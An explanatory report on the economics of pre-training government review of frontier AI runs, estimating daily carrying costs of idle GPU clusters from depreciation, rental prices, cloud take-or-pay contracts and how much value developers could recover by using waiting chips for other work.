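# What it costs to hold AI compute while a training run awaits government review

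## What would a government review hold up before a training run?

A pre-training review is a proposed requirement that a government assess and approve a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, before a developer starts it. Supporters want officials to weigh the risks of a powerful model before it exists. The most direct cost would come from waiting. A large run needs tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), and a developer that has bought or rented them would keep paying while officials read the application. The cost of the wait depends on which work the review holds up, because it would not stop everything a developer does.

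### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of current capability. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run for such a model as the last step of an expensive search. Before that run, companies run many experiments at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Meanwhile, other staff collect text and images, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material.

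Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

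Reinforcement learning is part of the next stage, post-training. The model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing computer programs, people or software score the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers alternate between testing the model and training it this way until it meets their specifications. They then build it into a product and release it, and can keep updating it for some time without repeating pretraining.

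A pre-training review takes place before a training run begins, and it would normally hold up the start of pretraining, which is a stage in making a model. During the review, developers could continue small experiments and data work, and could keep serving customers with existing models.

Reinforcement learning and other post-training are harder to fit into a review rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as needing only moderate computing power, but finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer could make an approved base model much more capable without further review if the rule covered only new pretraining runs. Covering every large run might mean that the same model needs approval more than once.

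### One run, one cluster, one company

The easiest mistake in estimating the cost of a delay is to confuse the training run, the cluster reserved for it, and all the computing power the company controls.

A training run is a job with a beginning and an end. Its size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For language models, engineers commonly approximate this as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run, by the count of the research group Epoch AI, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26.

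Regulators like compute thresholds, which are amounts of training FLOP above which a rule applies, because a developer chooses both N and D before the run starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, so governments use computation as a stand-in they can check in advance. A threshold also exempts everyone below it. It needs regular revision, since Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers may be tempted to stay just under it.

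The cluster is the set of accelerators, joined by a fast network, on which the run takes place. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100 from 2022, it needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A month's wait for permission would therefore be about as long as the run itself. The cluster takes on other work after the run ends. The developer may not own the cluster. SpaceX, for instance, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

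Company compute is all the computing power a developer uses, including in data centers owned by others. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides it into research, training, and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI has disclosed the electric power of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1.7 million chips. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 6 percent of that. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, an average of about $137 million a day, but a review would not hold up most of that computing.

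Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable systems need a large fraction of a company's computing power for months. Denain and Wu found in 2026 that final runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computation for research and development. Both can be right, because Belfield describes the share in use at one time, while Denain and Wu add up spending over time. A run that occupies 60 percent of the research chips for three months uses only 15 percent of the year's research computation. The cost of a delay depends on the 60 percent, because those chips would be standing ready on the day the developer asks to begin.

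### The parts of the cost

Opportunity cost is the value of the best use given up by waiting. If a cluster sits idle when it could have been training a model, the opportunity cost is the value of that training. If the cluster does other useful work instead, the opportunity cost is the value of the training minus the value of that work.

A hold is the time between the day a developer is ready to start a run and the day it is allowed to start. It can be shorter than the review, because a developer can apply before it is ready. If a review takes 90 days and the developer applies 60 days before its data, code and chips are ready, the hold is 30 days. If it applies on the day they are ready, the hold is the full 90 days.

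The cost of a hold has three parts. The carrying cost is what the reserved chips cost per day whether or not anyone uses them. The recovery share is the fraction of the carrying cost that the developer earns back by putting the waiting chips to other work. The loss from being late is what the developer forgoes because its model arrives after it otherwise would have, for example customers who have signed with a competitor in the meantime. Put together:

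cost of hold = T × K × (1 − r) + L(T)

Here T is the length of the hold in days, K is the daily carrying cost, r is the recovery share, and L(T) is the loss from being late, which grows with T but not necessarily in proportion.

The two terms can change independently. A developer that finds perfectly good work for its waiting chips reduces the first term to zero but still releases its model late. If every competitor faces the same hold, the loss from being late may shrink, while the rent on the chips stays the same. L should include only the loss caused by the lateness itself, because adding all the revenue the model would have earned in a month to the cost of a month of idle chips risks counting the same month twice.

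No AI regulator has yet produced a record for estimating T. The closest long American record comes from environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

### Who has proposed approval before training

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, floated an approach like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A review like the FDA's would come before release, when the model has already been trained.

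Belfield proposes government review before training, introduced in steps. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already prepare safety cases. The assessment would cover the capabilities and risks the developer expects, its information security, and its testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. In time, regulators might have to approve particular runs beforehand, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, and a run would not go ahead unless they were assured that its risks were low enough. To enforce this, Belfield suggests that governments let only compliant companies accumulate the chips needed for such a run.

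Belfield expects the burden to be small, because companies already spend months on planning and internal checks before a frontier run, and sharing a risk assessment adds little to that. This is plausible for the paperwork, but it does not account for the wait for approval. Belfield's outline of the approval step sets no deadline for the regulator's answer, so a company could produce an excellent safety case at trivial expense and still have to leave its cluster idle for half a year.

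The most prominent recent proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic. In June 2026 it called for government authority to block risky models, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported as a power over deployment. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines legislation on five principles, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The government could block commercial releases, internal training and internal use where the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei says these decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials do not make them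 arbitrarily or in secret. The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run of its own, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

A power to block training runs is weaker than a duty to obtain approval. Under Belfield's final step, training can't start on the chips until the regulator approves it, whereas Amodei's proposal, as far as it goes, lets the run begin unless the government blocks it. The wording of a statute could remove this difference. If it gave an agency 30 days to object to each risk assessment before training started, every frontier run would face a hold of up to 30 days, even if nobody objected.

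Amodei also suggests a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable new model could not help develop its successors. This would not require developers to hold any cluster while they wait for permission to train.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have the power to block training. But Lifland doubts that a well-defined process can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Weak risk assessment could affect the length of a hold as well as its fairness, since officials who cannot measure a risk have no obvious point at which to stop studying it.

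### What the law requires now

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not appear to require government approval before a training run. Each has some form of oversight, but it applies at a different stage or does not make the developer wait.

The main American instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists calls it the first federal review framework for frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and its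 critics worried that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, as Lawfare reported. Section 3(c) of the final order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents this as the end of the idea of an "FDA for AI", but points out that the classified benchmark is the kind of tool a mandatory regime would need.

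The order differs from a pre-training review because it is voluntary and comes later. Developers can consult the government about models still under development, but the 30 days of access come once there is a model to hand over. By then the cluster that did the pretraining can be busy with other work, so a delay postpones revenue rather than leaving a training cluster waiting to start.

The framework may not be voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Within weeks of the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, which the Center for American Progress says left the framework voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's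 *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same verdict, also citing the limits that OpenAI placed on GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, likewise writes of de facto licensing, and notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers because the government has not published it. These descriptions fairly capture what happened to releases, but in each case the model already existed when the government stepped in, so we can infer little about how officials would handle a request to start training.

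Levi and colleagues explain that Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before deployment, and that developers take part voluntarily. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require security assessments and registration before certain generative AI services launch to the public, so these rules also apply at release.

The European Union's rules apply closest to the start of a training run. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, one fiftieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since developers plan their computation in advance, the notice can be due during training or before it begins. The Act also requires providers to evaluate these models and reduce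 serious risks, among other duties, but they can start a run without waiting for the Commission to reply to the notice.

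## What does a day of unused computing power cost?

There are three sensible ways to estimate K, the daily carrying cost of reserved chips. For 100,000 Nvidia H100s at ordinary market prices, the estimates range from about $2 million to almost $7 million a day. Much of the difference depends on how long a chip stays worth having and what the developer's contracts require it to pay.

### Three measures of the same loss

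Accounting depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads a chip's purchase price over its assumed useful life. It is easy to look up because companies publish the useful lives they assume, though they have some freedom in choosing them. Economic depreciation is the actual fall in what a chip could earn or be sold for. It is closer to what the owner loses, but companies don't report it in their accounts, so analysts have to infer it from market prices. The rental price is what a customer pays to use the chip for an hour.

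Anyone estimating the cost of a hold should pick one of these and leave out the other two. A landlord whose flat stands empty for a month loses a month's rent. The flat also ages by a month, but the rent was meant to pay for that, so adding the ageing to the lost rent would count it twice. Chips work the same way:

rental price ≈ economic depreciation + cost of capital + running costs + profit

The cost of capital is the return that the money spent on the chips could have earned elsewhere. Running costs include electricity, cooling, buildings and staff. Accounting depreciation is an estimate of the economic depreciation on the right-hand side. Because rent also covers capital and running costs, a rental figure will usually be larger than a depreciation figure for the same chips, and both can be accurate.

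For a rented cluster, K is the rent in the contract. For a cluster the developer owns, the market rent is the better estimate as long as somebody would pay to use the chips. If nobody would, depreciation gives a lower estimate. A hold costs the owner something even though the money for the chips is already spent, because it uses up part of the chips' working life. If newer chips make them obsolete before they wear out, an idle day shortens that life as much as a busy one.

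### How long does a chip stay useful?

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every day:

daily depreciation = N × (P − S) / (365 × Y)

N is the number of chips, P is the installed price of each, Y is the useful life in years, and S is what each chip will sell for at the end of that life. Analysts often set S to zero. The daily charge then depends heavily on Y, since halving Y doubles the charge.

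The large cloud companies have mostly chosen long depreciation periods for their servers. Under their 2025 policies, Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon used six years in 2024 but then cut the period to five for some of its servers, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. These periods apply to servers in general, not just those used for AI.

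In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips last only two to three years and that the big cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The main argument for such short lives is that chips become obsolete. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, and each does more work for the same electricity, so a data center with a fixed power supply forgoes more computing the longer it keeps running old chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the older Hopper chips (the H100's generation) even for free.

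Physical wear also supports this case, though less strongly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their main memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would cause an interruption each year. Many of these faults need only a restart or a replaced part, so 9 percent is a high estimate of how many chips fail permanently.

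Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. It said customers were still running the A100, a chip from 2020, at high utilization in 2025. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, so rental prices are a better test. Customers have no reason to pay for obsolete chips.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) tracks the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, and it also sells price data and arranges some rentals itself. The price rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when the chip was more than three years old. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell arrived. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three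 years earlier, and some renewals ran through 2028.

If a company installed a chip in spring 2023 for $40,000, the chip's book value by spring 2026 was zero under three-year depreciation and $16,000 under five-year depreciation. A one-year contract at $2.35 an hour would then bring in about $20,600 before running costs. That is more than the five-year book value, so a three-year life looks too short for this generation of chips.

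Those who argue that GPUs have short useful lives can still point to the earlier fall in prices. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. From the midpoint of that range to the October 2025 low, the price fell by 44 percent, or about 21 percent a year. The recovery came during a shortage, when memory prices were rising sharply and suppliers had no spare chips, so a glut could push rents down again.

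Even so, if rents had kept falling by 21 percent a year, an H100 would have rented for about $0.94 an hour in early 2028, still several times the cost of its electricity. A chip whose rent falls at that rate earns 73 percent of its five-year rent in the first three years. The two camps are therefore partly arguing about different things, because a chip can lose most of its value in three years and still be worth running in its fifth.

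This matters for a hold because a cluster waiting for a frontier run may well be new. If a chip's value falls in line with that 21 percent decline, it loses about 30 percent of its price in the first year, compared with 20 percent under five-year straight-line depreciation. In a shortage, a chip may lose hardly any market value over several months, but an owner who leaves it idle still loses the rent it could have earned.

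The newest prices show no collapse. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, an hourly average of prices from cloud companies and marketplaces that, for the H100, also includes the contract survey. In mid-November 2026 its page listed $2.82 per GPU-hour for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200, a Blackwell chip, but didn't clearly date either figure. The H100 figure had hardly changed since July 2025, when it was $2.79. The composite did not reflect the jump in contract prices, partly because sellers of on-demand capacity seldom change their list prices and instead sell out when demand rises.

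Lenders also seem to accept a life of about five years. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the debt. The chipmaker Broadcom supports $30 billion of the loan, so investors are relying on Broadcom as much as on the chips for that portion, but they lent the other $4.5 billion without its backing.

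A useful life of five years is a reasonable central assumption for recently bought chips, with three years as a pessimistic case. If a developer rents its chips, their useful life matters mostly to the supplier.

### What the contracts oblige a developer to pay

A customer can rent chips on demand, paying by the hour and stopping at any time, or reserve them for months or years at a lower price. In October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, an H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $1.95 on a one-year contract, typically with a quarter paid in advance. At the midpoints of those ranges, the on-demand price was about 50 percent higher.

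A developer planning a frontier run can't count on paying that premium so it can return its chips during a hold. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, so a developer that returned its chips might not get them back. AI companies mostly sign contracts for four or five years, in blocks of 50 megawatts, 100 megawatts or more. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model.

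Long contracts often have take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its contracts to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before it sold shares. Zinner (2026) found in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions.

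The table combines those terms with the updated amounts from the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Each daily figure is the contract's minimum divided by the number of days in the contract, except for SpaceX, where the monthly fee is known.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term | Average per day | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
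| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $45 million | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $30 million | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $18 million | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $102 million at full delivery | 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |

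A commitment to spend a minimum amount is more flexible than a commitment to pay for particular chips. If the supplier totals Anthropic's spending over several years, Anthropic could make up for a quiet month during a hold by spending more later, and the hold might cost nothing under that contract. If the supplier totals spending every month, Anthropic loses what it pays for the unused capacity. With a fixed monthly fee for a named cluster, Anthropic can't make up for an idle month later.

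Sean also points out that the clouds collect payment only as they deliver capacity, so a hold that begins before the chips arrive costs little rent until they do. Anthropic can use this to some extent. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, for the facilities where Anthropic leases its own chips, it secures the data center early and commits to the chips only when it knows better what it needs. A developer that expected a long review could delay committing to chips in the same way, but in a shortage it would risk losing its place in the queue.

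The SpaceX contracts are the most flexible of the large ones, but less flexible than they first appeared. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that the 90-day clause now applies only after non-cancelable periods ending in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore exit one agreement in early April 2027 at the earliest, and the other at the end of May.

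Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for $920 million a month until mid-2029 (The Straits Times, *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google*, 2026). It too can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

A right to cancel on 90 days' notice does little to reduce the cost of a hold. A developer that gives notice on the first day still owes 90 days' rent, so it saves nothing if the hold is shorter than that. Notice does limit the bill in a longer hold, but the developer may have no chips left when it gets permission to train. The supplier would probably find another customer. In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers because advanced AI computing was so scarce.

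Short commitments also cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer worried about regulatory delay could protect itself by renting for shorter periods, but it would pay the higher price even in years when no review delayed it.

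Anthropic can still get out of some of its commitments. Of the $895.4 billion it had signed for by early November, about $213.8 billion came with termination rights it could use or depended on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Roughly three quarters of the total had neither such rights nor such conditions.

### A worked example with 100,000 H100s

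Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s ready to start a run. If each cost $40,000 to install, including its share of the server and network, the cluster cost $4 billion. Assume the cluster will be worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

Over five years, straight-line depreciation is $4 billion / (5 × 365), or about $2.2 million a day. Over three years, it is about $3.7 million a day. If the chips instead lose 30 percent of their value in the first year, as in the declining-rent case, economic depreciation averages about $3.3 million a day that year.

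The rental value of 100,000 chips for 24 hours is about $5.6 million at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, and about $6.8 million at the composite index price of $2.82. Much of the gap between rental value and depreciation is the cost of capital. If the developer could have earned 10 percent a year on its $4 billion, tying up that money costs another $1.1 million a day while the chips are new. Five-year depreciation and the cost of capital together come to $3.3 million a day, which leaves $2.3 million of the $5.6 million for electricity, buildings, staff and the supplier's profit.

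Idle chips use less electricity, and an owner keeps that saving. Anthropic described SpaceX's first Colossus data center as having more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, which is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. If idling cuts this by 1 kilowatt per chip and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cluster of about 100,000 chips saves about $190,000 a day, which reduces the owner's loss from $5.6 million to about $5.4 million.

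The electricity saving should be subtracted only from the rental value, because depreciation doesn't include electricity. An owner who uses depreciation should instead add the cost of the power that idle chips still draw, about $80,000 a day on these assumptions. A developer that rents at a fixed price including power saves nothing, because the supplier pays for the electricity.

The price of the run itself provides a sense of scale. The earlier estimate of 29 days for 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s took each chip to sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about 40 percent of its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 9.9 × 10^14. At this utilization the run needs

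10^26 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

At $2.35 an hour, that is $165 million of computing. Every day the cluster stands idle beforehand adds 3.4 percent to that.

### The same cluster with newer chips

A developer starting a frontier run today would probably use a newer chip than the H100. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same arithmetic, more than twice the H100's peak. The table uses a round $60,000 for the installed cost of each B200. Each $10,000 difference in that cost would change the cluster's daily depreciation over five years by about $0.55 million. Both rental values use the composite index.

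| | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed installed cost per chip | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Depreciation per day over five years | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |
| Depreciation per day over three years | $3.7 million | $5.5 million |
| Rental price per GPU-hour | $2.82 | $3.68 |
| Rental value per day | $6.8 million | $8.8 million |
| GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | 70 million | 31 million |
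| Length of the run | 29 days | 13 days |

An idle day costs more with the newer chips, even though the run itself costs less, at about $114 million at these prices compared with $198 million on H100s. Each day of delay therefore adds nearly 8 percent to the cost of the run on the newer chips. A developer willing to take 29 days would need only about 44,000 B200s, and an idle day would then cost $3.9 million. But developers have tended to use better chips to train bigger models, so the larger cluster is more realistic.

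Actual contracts can cost much more than the index price. In June 2026 Anthropic's fee to SpaceX was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. At that rate 100,000 chips cost $12.6 million a day, more than twice the $5.6 million in the H100 example. The hourly rate isn't directly comparable with the H100 price, because it is an average across everything Anthropic rented at two sites and includes any premium SpaceX charged for a short commitment. It is still the best public evidence of what a frontier developer agreed to pay for a very large cluster in 2026.

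### Set against Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. That was more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the whole first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

The hypothetical H100 cluster would cost $5.6 million a day, about 5 percent of that bill. The B200 cluster would account for about 8 percent, and 100,000 chips at the June SpaceX rate for about 12 percent. Most of the rest of the bill pays for work that would continue during a review.

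These shares will shrink if the cluster stays the same size while the company grows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), citing a later amendment, reported that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about $194 million a day, and $5.6 million is less than 3 percent of it. But training clusters are growing too. If a run needed all 325,000 GPUs in the June deal, an idle day would waste $41 million, or 38 percent of Anthropic's daily computing bill in the third quarter.

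Under take-or-pay terms, Anthropic would pay these sums with or without a hold, but a hold would leave it with less computing for the money. A large developer with cash in the bank can absorb that for a while, but its income is less predictable than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic does not have that flexibility with Google or Amazon.

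## Would the chips really stand idle?

A developer paying $5.6 million a day for 100,000 chips has a strong reason to use them during a hold, and in 2026 it would usually have plenty of other work to choose from. This would reduce the daily costs given so far, which are for an idle cluster. The saving depends on how much that work is worth and whether the developer knows when the hold will end.

### The recovery share

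If a developer earns back a share r of the carrying cost, each day of a hold costs K × (1 − r) instead of K. The table applies three values of r to clusters of 100,000 chips, using prices from the previous section.

| Cluster | Nothing recovered (r = 0) | Half recovered (r = 0.5) | Nine tenths recovered (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at $2.35 an hour | $5.6 million a day | $2.8 million | $0.56 million |
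| B200s at $3.68 an hour | $8.8 million a day | $4.4 million | $0.88 million |
| GPUs at Anthropic's June rate from SpaceX | $12.6 million a day | $6.3 million | $1.3 million |

Choosing between rent and depreciation changed the estimate for the H100 cluster by a factor of about three. Moving r from 0 to 0.9 changes it by a factor of ten, so effort to estimate the cost of a hold is better spent on r than on depreciation schedules.

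r is harder to look up. If the developer sublets the chips, it earns back the rent it collects. If it uses them to serve customers, it earns back the extra revenue, or the rent it would otherwise have paid for more chips. Experiments bring in no money, so the best measure of their value is what the developer would have been willing to pay to run them.

Often the developer only reorders its work. Suppose it runs the experiments planned for January in November, and the training run in January. The chips do the same total work over the winter, so r is close to 1, although the new model still arrives late. If the developer instead fills the gap with experiments it hadn't thought worth paying for, r is lower.

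In cash terms, r can exceed 1 when customers pay more for a chip's output than the chip costs. A developer that reserved such chips for training presumably expected the new model to be worth even more. That forgone value belongs in L, the loss from being late.

### How developers divide their computing

Anthropic's spending shows how much other work there is for the chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 paid for research and development, and less than a third for serving customers. Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI put the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for inference, about a 60/40 split.

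Anthropic spent less than a third of its first-half bill, or less than $16.5 million a day, on computing for customers. The example cluster of H100s, at $5.6 million a day, would have increased that computing by at least a third. By the third quarter, Anthropic's total bill had roughly doubled from its first-half pace. If the share for customers stayed the same, the cluster would have added at least a sixth. A company that is turning customers away could plausibly sell that much more, though perhaps not immediately.

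Research could use a cluster too, because most research computing goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. The estimate is old, and OpenAI is far larger now, but Denain and Wu's more recent comparison of several companies supports the same conclusion.

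Safety research is a much smaller category. Anthropic began publishing measurements of its development work in September 2026, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how it allocates computing. About 6 percent of its research computing went to safety between July 13 and July 20, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. The share was about 12 percent within the research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the classifiers that screen Claude's traffic for misuse.

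If about two thirds of the third-quarter bill went to research, 6 percent of that is roughly $4.3 million a day. Adding a waiting cluster worth $5.6 million a day would more than double that amount. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs much less computing than frontier training. So if a government hoped developers would use a hold for safety research, the staff might do so, but most of the chips would have to do something else.

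### What raises the recovery share

The most important influence is scarcity. Forlini (2026) writes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing, for which it faces intense competition. If a hold had freed a cluster in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have used it instead of some of the expensive short-term capacity it was buying, and r might have been above 1.

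This can reverse if customers leave, as Kahn warns they could. A developer would then have spare chips, and a waiting cluster would add to the surplus. The surplus would also push rents down, so K would fall for anyone signing a new rental contract, but a developer with an old contract would keep paying the old price.

A backlog of experiments also raises r. Researchers at these companies generally have more ideas than chips to test them on. But extra chips help less and less if the number of researchers stays the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and that computing without researchers has nothing worth running. One way to model this, which Tadepalli takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

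software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

We can use this for a rough estimate of r. Assume the developer was already running experiments up to the point where the last one was just worth its rent, and that it hires nobody during the hold. Let x be the size of the waiting cluster relative to the chips already running experiments. Then

r ≈ ((1 + x)^0.45 − 1) / (0.45 × x)

The numerator is the gain in progress from adding the cluster. The denominator is what that gain would be if every added chip were as useful as the last one before the hold. For a cluster half the size of the experimental fleet, r is about 0.89. In the earlier example of a run that occupies 60 percent of the research chips, x is 1.5 and r is about 0.76. If the run occupied 80 percent of them, r would be about 0.59.

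The exponents are guesses, though Tadepalli says the article's conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. The formula may also understate r at companies where AI does part of the research, because idle chips there can supply labor as well as computing. At Anthropic, for example, idle chips could run more copies of Claude to think up experiments as well as carry them out. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

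### What lowers it

Subletting is probably the hardest use of an idle cluster to arrange. Cloud contracts often forbid customers to resell what they rent. A developer that owns its chips has more freedom to sublet them, but its competitors are the most likely tenants for a very large cluster, and the data center may also hold the weights of its unreleased models. Most large customers want a lease of a year or more, but the developer can offer only a few weeks.

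A training cluster is also specialized. Its owner has paid for a fast network joining all the chips so that they can work on one job. Serving customers and running most experiments take much smaller groups of chips, so they benefit little from the expensive network. The chips still run well, but the developer may be using capacity that cost, say, $2.35 an hour for work it could have done on a cheaper cluster.

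Getting the chips back can also be a problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that developers may not be able to shift to research some of the compute that serves their models through cloud partners. A developer that lent its waiting chips to customers this way might have to break promises to get them back when approval came.

Switching a cluster to other work and back takes time. Suppose engineers need three days to move other work onto the cluster, and three more to clear it and retest the network before the run. A 30-day hold then leaves 24 useful days, so r can't exceed 0.8 even if the other work is worth the full rent. In a 10-day hold, r can't exceed 0.4. A very short hold can therefore cost more per day than a longer one.

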